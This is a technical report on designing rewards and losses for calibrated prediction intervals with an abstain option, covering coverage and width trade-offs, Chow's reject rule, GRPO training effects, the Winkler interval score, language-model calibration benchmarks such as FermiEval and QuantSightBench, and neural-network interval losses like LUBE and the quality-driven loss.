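# Reward design for calibrated interval predictions with an option to abstain

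## Prediction intervals, coverage, width and the option to abstain

A prediction interval answers a numerical question with a lower and an upper bound, as in "The parcel will take between 20 and 35 minutes". Machine-learning models can give such intervals, whether as two numbers from a neural network or in words from a language model. They can also learn to decline, for example by answering "I don't know", when no range is worth giving. One way to teach both is with a reward, a number that scores each answer once the true value is known. Training pushes the model towards the answers that score best, so the scoring largely determines how often the range contains the truth, how wide it is and how often the model declines.

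### Ten deliveries

Suppose a courier firm's model forecasts delivery times in minutes, and the firm wants ranges that contain the true time for 80% of parcels.

| Parcel | Area | Interval | True time | Width | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | city | 20–30 | 26 | 10 | hit |
| 2 | city | 25–40 | 31 | 15 | hit |
| 3 | city | 15–25 | 24 | 10 | hit |
| 4 | city | 20–35 | 22 | 15 | hit |
| 5 | city | 10–20 | 17 | 10 | hit |
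| 6 | city | 25–35 | 33 | 10 | hit |
| 7 | city | 30–50 | 38 | 20 | hit |
| 8 | country | 40–70 | 49 | 30 | hit |
| 9 | country | 35–60 | 71 | 25 | miss |
| 10 | country | 45–60 | 68 | 15 | miss |

An interval is a hit if it contains the true value and a miss otherwise. Coverage is the share of intervals that are hits, here 8/10 = 80%. Width is the upper bound minus the lower bound. The ten widths add up to 160 minutes, so the mean width is 16 minutes.

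The nominal level is the coverage that the intervals are meant to have, written 1 − α. The courier's is 80%, with α = 0.2; a level of 90%, with α = 0.1, is a common choice. Calibration in general means agreement between stated uncertainty and observed frequency, and for intervals it means coverage equal to the nominal level. The ten forecasts pass that test at 80%. Had the firm wanted 90%, the same intervals would fall ten points short. (Ten forecasts are far too few to settle the matter, though: a model whose true coverage is 90% still gets eight hits or fewer in about 26% of such batches.)

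Much of the theory only requires coverage of at least 1 − α. Requiring exactly 1 − α is stricter, because coverage above that level also counts as an error. *Uncertainty quantification for expectation-calibrated predictions* (2026) describes coverage far above the nominal level as a possible sign of needlessly wide intervals, though it deals with confidence intervals, which are ranges for an unknown parameter rather than for a single outcome.

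Neither coverage nor width works as a reward on its own. A model rewarded only for coverage can maximize its score by giving every question an interval wide enough to always contain the true value, such as "between zero and a million minutes". *Reliability and Sharpness in Border Crossing Traffic Interval Prediction* (2017) makes the same point about traffic forecasts, where widening the intervals easily achieves high coverage but makes them useless in practice. Rewarding only narrowness leads the model to answer with a single point, which has zero width but almost never matches the true value of a continuous quantity.

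Rewarding closeness to the nominal level instead of coverage itself also fails. The model can answer "zero to a million" for eight parcels out of every ten and give an arbitrary single point for the other two. Its coverage will be almost exactly 80%, but the firm will have learned nothing about any parcel. A usable reward therefore has to penalize both width and misses, with some relative weight between them. Proper scoring rules set that weight so that a forecaster does best on average by reporting what it believes. The Winkler interval score is the standard example for intervals.

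### Average coverage and coverage on each kind of input

The courier's 80% is an average over two groups. All seven city intervals are hits, but only one of the three country intervals is. The 80% on the firm's website is therefore correct overall but misleading to a customer on a farm.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes marginal coverage, which is averaged over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which is measured at each given input. In its example, a doctor gives each patient a range for the expected fall in blood pressure. The ranges can be correct for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25, provided that they are correct for more than 95% of older patients.

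A patient or a customer wants conditional coverage, but it can't be guaranteed in full generality with useful intervals. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier result that guaranteeing the nominal level at every input, for every possible distribution of the data, requires intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input, except at individual input values that occur with positive probability. They then consider a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in any subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to give everyone 99.5% intervals. If only 0.5% of all intervals miss, then even when every miss falls in a single group that is a tenth of the population, that group's miss rate is 5%. Their main theorem is that no method can achieve an essentially shorter expected length than this sort of padding.

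These results limit what anyone can guarantee without assumptions about the data, but a reward can still favour the right interval for each input. A penalty on a whole batch's coverage constrains only the average, so extra hits in the city can offset misses in the country. If the reward scores each answer separately, the best interval for a farm parcel depends only on the information the model has about that parcel, though training may not find it.

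### The abstain answer and Chow's rule

For some inputs, every interval has a low expected reward, because a narrow one will probably miss and a wide one incurs too large a width penalty. The model can instead abstain and receive the abstain reward. Under Chow's rule, it should abstain when the expected reward of the best available prediction is below the abstain reward. *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing* (Noskov, Fishkov and Panov, 2023) traces the reject option to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970.

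If a hit earns a reward of 1 and a miss earns 0, answering with the best interval for a parcel earns p on average, where p is the probability of a hit. The model should answer when p is above the abstain reward and abstain when p is below it. A parcel with an even chance of a hit should therefore get an interval when the abstain reward is 0.3 and an "I don't know" when it is 0.6.

More generally, if a correct answer earns c, a wrong one w and abstaining a, the point of indifference is

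$$p^* = \frac{a - w}{c - w}.$$

Several familiar schemes are special cases. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading has c = 1 and w = a = 0, which gives p* = 0, so a guess with any chance of being right beats abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that most popular benchmarks for language models have this defect. It proposes telling the model a confidence target t, then giving 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −t/(1 − t) for a mistake, which makes p* = t. The deduction for a mistake is 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper prints 2, apparently a slip) and 9 at t = 0.9. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 − τ for a correct answer, −τ for a mistake and 0 for abstaining. At τ = 0.85, these are +0.15, −0.85 and 0. This is the previous scheme with t = τ and every score multiplied by 1 − τ, so the threshold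 is again τ.

Chow studied classification, where the model picks a label or declines and receives a penalty c. The model should decline when the most probable label has a probability of at most 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when c = 0.2, the model must determine whether this probability exceeds 0.8, but whether it is 0.88 or 0.96 does not affect the decision. Abstaining well therefore requires less information than stating a calibrated probability.

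*Regression with reject option and application to kNN* (Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui, 2020) covers a model that either predicts a single number and is penalized by the squared error, or abstains and takes a fixed penalty λ. The best prediction is the mean of the possible outcomes, and its expected squared error is their variance, so the model should abstain when the variance exceeds λ. In the courier's case, the model should abstain when the standard deviation exceeds 10 minutes if λ = 100, or 20 minutes if λ = 400. Raising λ makes abstaining rarer, the opposite of raising an abstain reward. Denis and colleagues point out that a fixed λ doesn't control the share of questions the model declines, which can be arbitrarily large if the inputs are hard enough. They propose instead to choose in advance what fraction of questions the model may decline, and to set the threshold so that it uses up that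 fraction.

Research on models that may decline to answer is called selective prediction. In that field, "coverage" means the share of questions that the model answers. Terven and colleagues use the word this way, as do Inácio, Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) in *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning*. Rubi and Katz (2026) need both ideas in *Selective Prediction Intervals*, so they call the share answered the acceptance rate. This report uses their term from here on, and coverage always means the share of intervals that are hits.

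Rubi and Katz warn that an abstain option also makes it easier to fake good coverage and width. If the courier's model declines all three country parcels, coverage on the remaining seven rises to 100% and mean width drops from 16 to 12.9 minutes, although no interval has changed. Only the acceptance rate, now 70%, shows that the improvement came from abstaining. Declining the widest interval does not always raise coverage either. Here that interval belongs to parcel 8, which was a hit, and without it coverage falls to 7/9, or 78%. Inácio and colleagues similarly caution that wide intervals need not go with large errors, and that narrow ones can occur where a model misses systematically.

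Chow's rule describes the behaviour that a reward favours, but a model may behave differently. Its estimate of its own uncertainty can be wrong, and Noskov and colleagues note that variance estimates become unreliable for inputs far from the training data. The model may also fail to act on that estimate. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that when instructions set no confidence threshold, Google's Gemma 27B did not become as likely to abstain as to answer until its confidence fell to 38.6%. When the instructions did set a threshold, the model moved towards it but gave its own confidence too little weight, so a one-point rise in confidence offset only about a 0.66-point rise in the threshold.

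### Training on a scored answer

Reinforcement learning is a way to close the gap between the answers that earn a high reward and the answers the model gives. It treats the language model as a policy, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a question. Training repeatedly samples several answers from the policy, scores each one with the reward, and adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely and the lower-scoring ones less likely.

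*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, for mathematics problems. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question (64 in that work; Terven and colleagues, with a related method, sampled eight). Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and larger advantages produce larger changes. Two further terms limit how far a single update can move the policy and how far the policy drifts from a reference copy of the model.

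Suppose a parcel takes 31 minutes to arrive. An interval that contains the true time (a hit) earns 1 regardless of its width, a miss earns 0 and abstaining earns 0.4. The policy produces four answers: 25–40, 20–30, 32–45 and "I don't know". Their rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.4, with an average of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.41. The advantages are about +1.59 for the hit, −0.86 for each miss and +0.12 for abstaining, so this update makes "I don't know" slightly more likely. If one of the misses were a hit, the average would rise to 0.6 and the advantage of abstaining would fall to −0.47.

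Chow's rule compares the abstain reward with the expected reward of the best prediction, but GRPO compares it with the average reward of the policy's current answers, which may be mostly misses early in training. A model that could learn to give good intervals may therefore learn to abstain first, which is one way the collapse that fixed rewards for "I don't know" can cause might begin. Recovery is then difficult, because when every answer in a group abstains, they all earn the same reward and none is reinforced over the others. Implementations often set the advantage to zero in that case (*Self-Distilled Policy Gradient*, 2026), so the model learns nothing from the question.

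Dividing by the standard deviation can make a trivial difference in width move the model as strongly as the difference between a hit and a miss. Suppose the reward does penalize width, and four answers are all hits, earning 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.92. The last gets an advantage of +1.73, which is more than the only hit received in the previous example. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists among the method's trade-offs that advantages grow as the rewards in a group get closer together. Every word of an answer also receives the same advantage, so a bad upper bound lowers the advantage of a well-chosen lower bound.

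Neural networks are usually trained by gradient descent on a differentiable loss. The network outputs the interval's two bounds, and the slope of the loss with respect to each bound shows which way to move it and how steeply the loss responds. A loss that rewards hits, where the interval contains the true value, needs a smooth substitute for the hit, because the result jumps from miss to hit as the upper bound rises past the true value and the slope is zero everywhere else.

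Reinforcement learning needs no slope. Its update rests on the identity

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[r] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r\,\nabla \log \pi(\text{answer})\,\big],$$

where π(answer) is the probability that the policy gives to the sampled answer and r is the reward. The gradient on the right passes through the policy alone, and the reward enters only as a weight. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) stresses that this is why the reward can come from a simulator, a human-preference model or a pass-or-fail rule. "Hit or miss, and 0.4 for abstaining" is a perfectly good reward.

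The drawback of this kind of estimate is noise. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that it uses only the value of the reward and ignores how the reward changes nearby. An interval that misses by one minute and one that misses by an hour have the same effect on training unless the reward distinguishes them. Training also cannot reinforce an interval that the policy never samples, however well it would have scored.

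## The Winkler interval score and what it shows about language models' intervals

The Winkler interval score distinguishes near misses from distant ones. It is a loss, so lower is better. For an interval from l to u, a true value y and a nominal level of 1 − α, it is

$$S_\alpha(l,u;y) = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}\{y<l\} + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}\{y>u\}.$$

The Winkler score, for which lower is better, is the width of the interval plus a penalty if the true value falls outside it. The penalty is 2/α times the distance from the true value to the nearer bound. The multiplier 2/α is 10 at a nominal level of 80%, 20 at 90% and 200 at 99%.

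At the courier's 80% level, each minute outside the interval adds 10 to the loss. Parcel 9 had the interval 35–60 and took 71 minutes, so its loss is 25 + 10 × 11 = 135. Parcel 10's time fell 8 minutes outside its interval, so its loss is 15 + 80 = 95. For the eight hits, the loss is just the width of the interval, which adds up to 120. The mean loss is 35, and more than half of it comes from the penalties for the minutes outside the two missed intervals.

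*Better bootstrap t confidence intervals for the mean* (Owen, 2025) traces the formula to Robert Winkler's 1972 paper on interval estimation and to Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery's 2007 article on proper scoring rules.

### Why the honest interval costs least

Because the Winkler score is proper, its expected value is lowest for an honest forecaster, who gives the interval that leaves a probability of α/2 below it and α/2 above it. In other words, the bounds are the α/2 and 1 − α/2 quantiles of the forecaster's belief. (A quantile is the value below which the outcome falls with a given probability.)

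To see why, let f be the density of the forecaster's belief and F(x) the probability that the true value is at most x. The expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}[S] = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}\int_{-\infty}^{l}(l-y)f(y)\,dy + \frac{2}{\alpha}\int_{u}^{\infty}(y-u)f(y)\,dy.$$

Differentiating with respect to each bound and setting the result to zero gives

$$-1+\frac{2}{\alpha}F(l)=0 \;\Rightarrow\; F(l)=\frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad 1-\frac{2}{\alpha}\big(1-F(u)\big)=0 \;\Rightarrow\; F(u)=1-\frac{\alpha}{2}.$$

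The second derivatives are 2f(l)/α and 2f(u)/α, which are never negative, so this is a minimum. Raising the upper bound by a minute adds one minute of width, and it reduces the penalty by 2/α minutes if the parcel arrives later than that. The expected reduction equals the added width when the probability of a later arrival is α/2, which is 10% for the courier.

Owen derives the same score from quantile regression, which estimates a single quantile with the pinball loss. For the quantile at level τ, the loss is τ for each unit by which the truth exceeds the estimate and 1 − τ for each unit by which it falls short. Adding the pinball losses for the levels α/2 and 1 − α/2 and dividing the sum by α/2 gives the Winkler score.

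A forecaster minimizes expected Winkler loss by reporting the 90% interval with 5% probability on each side, which is usually not the shortest interval with 90% coverage. Suppose a parcel's delay follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 minutes, so that short delays are the most likely. The interval with 5% on each side runs from 0.5 to 30.0 minutes and has an expected loss of 39.7. The interval from 0 to 23.0 minutes also has 90% coverage and is six minutes narrower, but its expected loss is 43.0. Owen cites a 2014 proof by Frongillo and Kash that no scoring rule can elicit the shortest 90% interval, so changing the formula would not fix this.

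### What a wrong width costs

Suppose a model knows only that the true value lies in a range of length a, with every point equally likely, and that the nominal level is 90%. An interval in the middle of the range with coverage c has width ca. It misses with probability 1 − c, by an average distance of (1 − c)a/4, so its expected loss is

$$ca + 20\,(1-c)\,\frac{(1-c)\,a}{4} = a\,\big[c + 5(1-c)^2\big].$$

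| Interval | Coverage | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Single point at the median | 0% | 5.00a |
| Middle half of the range | 50% | 1.75a |
| Middle 65% | 65% | 1.26a |
| Middle 80% | 80% | 1.00a |
| Middle 90% (honest) | 90% | 0.95a |
| Full range | 100% | 1.00a |
| Twice the range | 100% | 2.00a |

The score heavily penalizes a single point or an interval far wider than the range, but it only weakly penalizes intervals near the optimum. A model that always gives the full range is never wrong, and its loss is only about 5% higher than an honest model's. Always giving the middle 80% of the range results in the same loss as giving all of it.

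This difference would be hard to detect in training. The honest interval's loss has a standard deviation of about 0.18a across questions, because it is 0.9a on most questions and up to 1.9a on a few. Its average advantage over the full range is only 0.05a. That advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 50 questions, and training a real policy would involve comparing many candidate widths at once.

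A good Winkler score is weak evidence of correct coverage. Owen gives an example that uses confidence intervals for a mean rather than prediction intervals. On samples of ten values from an exponential distribution, the method with the best Winkler score for 95% intervals, 1.90, covered the mean only 89.35% of the time. Another method had longer intervals and scored 1.94, but covered the mean 93.11% of the time. Owen considers the first method's coverage unacceptably low.

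### Units and the logarithmic version

The Winkler score is in the units of the answer, so changing the courier's forecasts from minutes to seconds multiplies every loss by 60. This doesn't change which interval is best for a single question, but the units matter a great deal when losses are added across questions. If the courier's model also forecasts next year's parcel volume, an interval 5,000 parcels wide adds more to the total loss than any plausible error about a delivery time.

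One remedy is to divide the score by a measure of scale. *RareCP* (2026), which compares forecasting methods for time series, divides it by the standard deviation of the series. This doesn't work for a one-off question with no history. Dividing by the true value would make the score improper, because small outcomes would count for more and the best interval would shift downwards.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) instead takes the logarithm of both bounds and of the true value before applying the formula. Width becomes log(u/l), so the interval 10–100 is as wide as 1,000–10,000, and a miss by a factor of two receives the same penalty at any magnitude. The score remains proper because the logarithm is strictly increasing, so the 5% quantile of log y is the logarithm of the 5% quantile of y. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) proves directly that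 the score is proper by differentiating the expected logarithmic loss, as above. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (Greenberg, 2018) restates a theorem of Gneiting and Raftery under which any non-decreasing function can replace the logarithm.

Greenberg recommends the original version for questions on similar scales, such as the year of an event in the 20th century, and the logarithmic version for positive quantities that span many orders of magnitude, such as the number of trees in the United States. The logarithmic version doesn't work when zero or negative values are possible, and the logarithmic width grows without limit as the lower bound approaches zero. In *FinBench*, Ghosh and Devarakonda (2026) avoid this problem for share prices by asking for an interval for the log return. The log return can be negative, so they score it with the original version.

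### Using the score as a reward

The obvious reward is the negative of the loss. Qin and Andriushchenko suggest their logarithmic version for reinforcement learning because it is proper. But propriety only concerns the average score, and the penalty for a single miss has no limit.

Suppose a parcel with an interval of 20–30 minutes gets lost and arrives after three days, or 4,320 minutes. At the 80% level its loss is 10 + 10 × 4,290 = 42,910, more than 1,200 times the courier's usual mean loss of 35. On the logarithmic scale the lost parcel counts for much less, but still a lot: its loss is 50.1, about 64 times the mean of 0.78 for the courier's ten parcels.

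The effect of such outliers depends on the training method. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss. When the truth lies above the interval, the slope with respect to the upper bound is 1 − 2/α, no matter how far above it lies. The lost parcel therefore shifts the upper bound no more than a parcel that arrives a minute after the upper bound. Reinforcement learning weights each sample in the update by its reward, so one extreme value can dominate a whole batch.

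GRPO limits this by dividing each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which also removes the dependence on units. But the division can reverse the incentive. Suppose again that the true value is uniform on a range of length a, and that some of the policy's answers are the honest 90% interval and the rest are the middle half of the range. The narrower interval scores better on 54% of questions, when it contains the truth or misses it by less than 0.02a. Its loss is at most 0.4a lower on those questions, but can be 3.6a higher on the others. After the division, both gaps produce advantages of the same size, so training drifts towards the narrower interval even though its expected loss is 1.75a rather than 0.95a. Subtracting the group's average without dividing would preserve the right preference, but would bring back the outliers and the dependence on units.

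Capping the loss has a different drawback. Suppose the courier caps it at 100 minutes, and the honest interval for a rural parcel is 120 minutes wide. The loss for that interval is always 100. The loss for a single point is less than 100 if the point falls within 10 minutes of the truth, so guessing a point is better than giving the honest interval. Giving zero reward for every miss also prevents outliers, but then the reward doesn't depend on the size of the miss.

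Greenberg encountered the same problems while designing an app that trains people to make calibrated predictions. One terrible answer could ruin a player's total. Players who gave an extremely wide interval to admit ignorance received a huge penalty, when they might reasonably have expected zero points. An option to abstain for a fixed loss λ solves the second problem. By Chow's rule, the model should abstain when even its honest interval has an expected loss above λ. In the uniform case, that happens when 0.95a exceeds λ. The honest interval is still best on the questions the model answers.

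### Fermi questions

Language models without special training for intervals make them too narrow. Epstein and colleagues tested this with FermiEval, a benchmark of estimation questions from the Science Olympiad, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The answer to each question is a power of ten (10^13 in this case). The model gives two whole-number exponents as the bounds of an interval, at a nominal level of 90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8%. The benchmark has 500 training and 500 test questions.

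The main tests used small commercial models: OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and a Grok model from xAI (Grok-3-mini according to the text, Grok 4 Fast according to the results table). On average, their 99% intervals contained the true answer only about 65% of the time. Restricting the bounds to whole exponents does not explain this low coverage, because with such coarse steps a well-calibrated interval should contain the answer at least 99% of the time, and often more.

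The table shows that the requested level mattered little for GPT-4o-mini. It also includes two corrections that Epstein and colleagues tried, one based on token probabilities and the other on conformal prediction. The Winkler scores are in orders of magnitude.

| Nominal level | Coverage, stated intervals | Coverage, token probabilities | Score, stated intervals | Score, token probabilities | Score, conformal |
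|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 63% | 85% | 27.9 | 33.3 | 20.8 |
| 95% | 59% | 89% | 55.6 | 52.7 | 42.7 |
| 99% | 64% | 90% | 237.6 | 191.0 | 109.0 |

The stated intervals contained the true value about 60% of the time at every confidence level. Their Winkler score grew almost in proportion to the miss multiplier, which is 20, 40 and 200 at the three levels. A model would produce this pattern if it gave nearly the same interval whatever level the prompt requested.

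The token-probability method uses the model's token probabilities instead of its written interval. It prompts the model for a single whole number and uses the probabilities of the possible first tokens to collect the most probable exponents until their total probability reaches the requested level. Coverage rises to between 85% and 90%, so GPT-4o-mini's probabilities contain information about its uncertainty that is missing from its written intervals. At the 90% level, coverage rises by 22 points, but the score worsens from 27.9 to 33.3 because the extra width adds more to the score than the avoided misses remove.

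Conformal prediction corrects the intervals after the model gives them, using a separate set of questions with known answers. For each question, it measures how far the truth lies outside the model's interval, counting the distance as negative if the truth is inside. It then sorts these distances from smallest to largest and picks the one at position ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where n is the number of questions. With 500 questions and a target coverage of 90%, that is the 451st smallest. It moves both ends of every new interval outward by this distance, or inward if the distance is negative. If the new questions resemble the old ones (more exactly, if they are exchangeable), coverage is at least 1 − α on average.

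All three models came close to the nominal levels after this correction. Averaged over the models, the score fell by about 25% at the 90% level, 28% at 95% and 59% at 99%. But the method applies the same margin to every interval, so it doesn't make the model any better at distinguishing hard questions from easy ones.

Epstein and colleagues explain the overconfidence with what they call a perception tunnel. On this theory, the model has a reasonable belief distribution over possible answers, but each response uses only a random slice of it, containing a share β of the probability. The model then reports the right quantiles of that slice as if it were the whole distribution. If the full distribution is correct, coverage should be (1 − α)β. With β = 0.65, this gives 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, reasonably close to GPT-4o-mini's 63%, 59% and 64%.

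A model that ignored the requested level would produce much the same numbers, so this agreement is weak support for the theory. The theory suggests a remedy that could also test it, which is to ask the same question many times and take the α/2 quantile of the lower bounds and the 1 − α/2 quantile of the upper bounds. If the theory holds, these quantiles converge to the honest interval for any β. Epstein and colleagues prove this convergence but report no experiment with the remedy.

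### Forecasts of news events

Qin and Andriushchenko tested larger and newer models on QuantSightBench, which contains 1,000 questions about events between September 2025 and January 2026. The answers are quantities such as the silver market's supply deficit in 2025 and the number of confirmed deaths in an air crash. All the models had knowledge cutoffs before September 2025. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 news articles and had to give 90% intervals.

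None of the 11 models reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 with 76.4% and GPT-5.4 with 75.3%. GLM-4.7 covered 62.7% and DeepSeek v3.2 61.5%. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, but even the best model's intervals missed more than twice as often as intended.

The logarithmic score separates models that coverage alone would rank close together. GPT-5.1 covered 74.6% of the true values, slightly less than GPT-5.4, but had a clearly better score. Claude Sonnet 4.5 covered 68.0% and scored poorly because its intervals were wide and still missed many of the true values. Widening every interval would be a poor fix for such a model, since many of its intervals are in the wrong place.

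Coverage was worst for large numbers. Most models' intervals covered more than 80% of the answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65% of those above 100,000, and several models' intervals covered less than half of the latter. Grouping questions by their true answer exaggerates this decline somewhat. A question with an unexpectedly large answer falls into a higher group and counts as a miss there, so even a calibrated forecaster would show some of this decline.

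The logarithmic score also worsened at this end of the scale, exceeding 10 for most models and reaching 23.7 for Gemini 3 Pro. These averages are hard to interpret because the score is sensitive to outliers. With natural logarithms, a miss by a factor of a million, which might happen when a model answers in the wrong unit, adds about 276 to the loss for that question. Such errors in fewer than one in ten answers could alone produce an average of 23.7.

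Qin and Andriushchenko tested three models at several confidence levels: GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Unlike GPT-4o-mini on FermiEval, all three widened their intervals as the level in the prompt rose from 80% to 95%, though not by enough. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 even scored better at higher levels. This is surprising because the miss multiplier rises from 10 to 40, so the same interval can never score better at the higher level. The intervals these two models gave at 95% would therefore have scored better at 80% than the ones they actually gave at 80%.

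When the prompt left out the level, GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75.3% to 68.2% and its loss rose from 7.32 to 11.44. Claude Opus 4.6 showed a similar change. More reasoning helped some models. Claude Opus 4.5's coverage rose from 65.4% at low effort to 72.6% at high effort, while GPT-5.1's coverage peaked at 78.4% at medium effort and fell to 76.0% at high effort.

The models' behaviour tracked question difficulty to some extent. Coverage was about 86% when a model needed one round of searching and about 65% when it needed five. Qin and Andriushchenko attribute this to difficulty, since a model keeps searching when the answer is hard to find. Intervals also tended to be wider, relative to the true value, when the model's central estimate was further off. Part of that trend may be an artefact, because width and error are both divided by the same true value. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross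 and colleagues (2025) found only a weak relationship between accuracy and confidence when six frontier models gave probability distributions for real-world quantities.

The shortfall also appears when models have data to analyse. *CausalDS* (2026) tests data-science agents on tasks that include giving 95% intervals for the average effect of a treatment. These are confidence intervals rather than prediction intervals, and each run included only 7 such tasks in one exam and 34 in the other. Still, coverage was below 95% for every model on both exams, and well below it for most. Some intervals missed because they were too narrow around a reasonable estimate, and others because they were centred on the wrong value.

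Models built to forecast time series can do much better. On hourly electricity data with a nominal level of 80%, *RareCP* reports coverage between 71% and 85% for eight such models, five of them within two points of the target. Neural networks can therefore produce intervals with roughly the right coverage, but the comparison with language models doesn't isolate the effect of training, because forecasting a regular series from its own history is easier than forecasting a news event.

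## Losses that trade batch coverage against width in neural networks

The Winkler score applies to one interval at a time. Other methods train neural networks on two averages over a batch of intervals, coverage and mean width. Khosravi and colleagues began this line of work in 2011 with lower upper bound estimation (LUBE), in which a small network outputs the two bounds directly.

### The coverage width-based criterion

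LUBE networks minimize a loss called the coverage width-based criterion (CWC):

$$\text{CWC} = W\left(1+\gamma\, e^{\,\eta\,(1-\alpha-c)}\right).$$

Here c is the batch's coverage and W is its mean width divided by the range of the true values. The switch γ is 1 when coverage is below the nominal level and 0 otherwise, and η is usually 50. The loss for a batch that reaches the nominal level is therefore just W. At a nominal level of 90%, coverage of 88% multiplies W by 3.7, and coverage of 80% multiplies it by 149.

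The penalty multiplies the width, so it has no effect when the width is zero. A network that answers every question with a single point gets a CWC of 0, the best possible score, even if every answer is wrong.

Training can lead a network to this zero-width solution if its intervals become narrow enough. Suppose every true value is uniform between 0 and 1, so that an interval of width w inside that range has coverage w. Below the 90% target the score is w(1 + e^(45 − 50w)), which peaks at about 2.6 × 10^17 when w is 0.02. Above that width, widening the interval lowers the score until coverage reaches the target, as intended. But if a network starts with intervals narrower than 0.02, or lands on them during a random search, it can get stuck, because the score then falls as the width shrinks to zero. Kabir, Khosravi and colleagues (2019) report in *Optimal Uncertainty-guided Neural Network Training*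 that training with the original criterion frequently ended at zero width.

### Repairs to the criterion

Khosravi and colleagues later added the penalty to the width instead of multiplying the two. A batch of single points that all miss now gets a score of e^45 instead of zero. But the exponential equals 1 at the target, so the score jumps by 1 when coverage drops below the target, the same increase as widening every interval by the full range of the data. (The original score also jumped at that point, by doubling.) A further version subtracts 1 from the exponential, so the penalty starts from zero.

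Removing the jump at the target coverage does not prevent zero-width intervals from minimizing the loss. *Computation of Ultra-Short-Term Prediction Intervals of the Power Prosumption* (2023) multiplies the width by the larger of 1 and an exponential penalty. This loss is continuous at the target, but a width of zero still gives a loss of zero.

A different problem remains even when the formula is continuous and additive. Kabir and colleagues describe networks that reach the coverage target by keeping their intervals narrow in critical situations, such as sudden rises and falls, and missing the true value by a long way. Several repairs therefore include the distance by which an interval misses:

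- G. Zhang and colleagues replace the exponential with a penalty on miss distances, which applies only while coverage is below the target.
- C. Wan and colleagues add the absolute coverage error to an interval score that equals the Winkler score multiplied by 2α.
- Kabir and colleagues add the mean miss distance to the width, plus a squared penalty for any departure from a target slightly above the nominal level. The margin allows for coverage being a little lower on new data.

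Kabir and colleagues compared these losses on forecasts of British wind power and electricity demand five minutes ahead. They trained 500 small networks with each earlier loss and 1,000 with their own. The table gives the averages for wind power at a nominal level of 90%, with distances as a percentage of the data's range. The last column is a rough Winkler score, calculated from the other columns as the width plus 20 times the miss rate times the mean miss distance.

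| Loss | Mean width | Coverage (standard deviation across networks) | Mean miss distance | Approximate Winkler score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LUBE | 4.61 | 90.1% (2.6 points) | 2.08 | 8.7 |
| Zhang | 4.82 | 90.1% (4.6 points) | 1.02 | 6.8 |
| Kabir | 6.01 | 90.2% (0.3 points) | 0.58 | 7.1 |
| Wan | 6.87 | 90.3% (0.5 points) | 0.39 | 7.6 |

LUBE gave the narrowest intervals, but its misses were more than three times as far outside the interval as those from Kabir and colleagues' loss, and by a rough calculation it has the worst Winkler score of the four losses. Zhang's loss has the best score, but its coverage varied so much between networks that any one network could easily be five percentage points off.

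These averages leave out the networks that failed. Kabir and colleagues report that about 91.7% of LUBE networks converged, and they discarded 5.2% of the converged networks, whose intervals were far too wide or too narrow. With their own loss, 99.8% of networks converged to sensible intervals. The comparison supports the claim that their loss trains more reliably, but it doesn't show for which inputs the intervals still missed the true value.

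### The quality-driven loss and PIVEN

Kabir and colleagues trained their networks by simulated annealing, a random search that needs no gradient. This is feasible for a network with ten hidden neurons but very slow for a deep one. In *Deep interval prediction model with gradient descend optimization method*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2019) dropped batch coverage from the loss so that they could train by gradient descent. Their loss scores each interval on its width, the distance from its midpoint to the true value, and how far the true value falls outside it. The weights on these three terms determine the coverage, so a user who wants 90% has to find suitable weights by trial. They report intervals that were 45% better on average than those of traditional LUBE models, with 66% less computing time.

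Pearce and colleagues (2018), in *High-Quality Prediction Intervals for Deep Learning*, kept the batch target. Their quality-driven loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{QD} = \frac{\sum_i k_i\,(u_i-l_i)}{\sum_i k_i} + \lambda\,\frac{n}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}\,\max\big(0,\,(1-\alpha)-c\big)^2,$$

where k is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, n is the batch size and λ sets the weight on coverage.

The first term is the mean width of only the intervals that contain the true value. *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems* (2021) explains that this avoids shrinking intervals that already miss.

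The second term comes from treating the number of hits as binomial. If each interval independently hits with probability 1 − α, coverage in a batch of n has variance α(1 − α)/n. Under a normal approximation, the negative log-likelihood of the observed coverage is proportional to the squared deviation multiplied by n/(α(1 − α)). Pearce and colleagues apply this penalty only when coverage is below 1 − α. For a batch of 100 at a nominal level of 90%, the penalty is 0.11λ at 89% coverage and 11.1λ at 80%. For a batch of 1,000, the penalties are ten times as large because the same shortfalls are much less likely to occur by chance.

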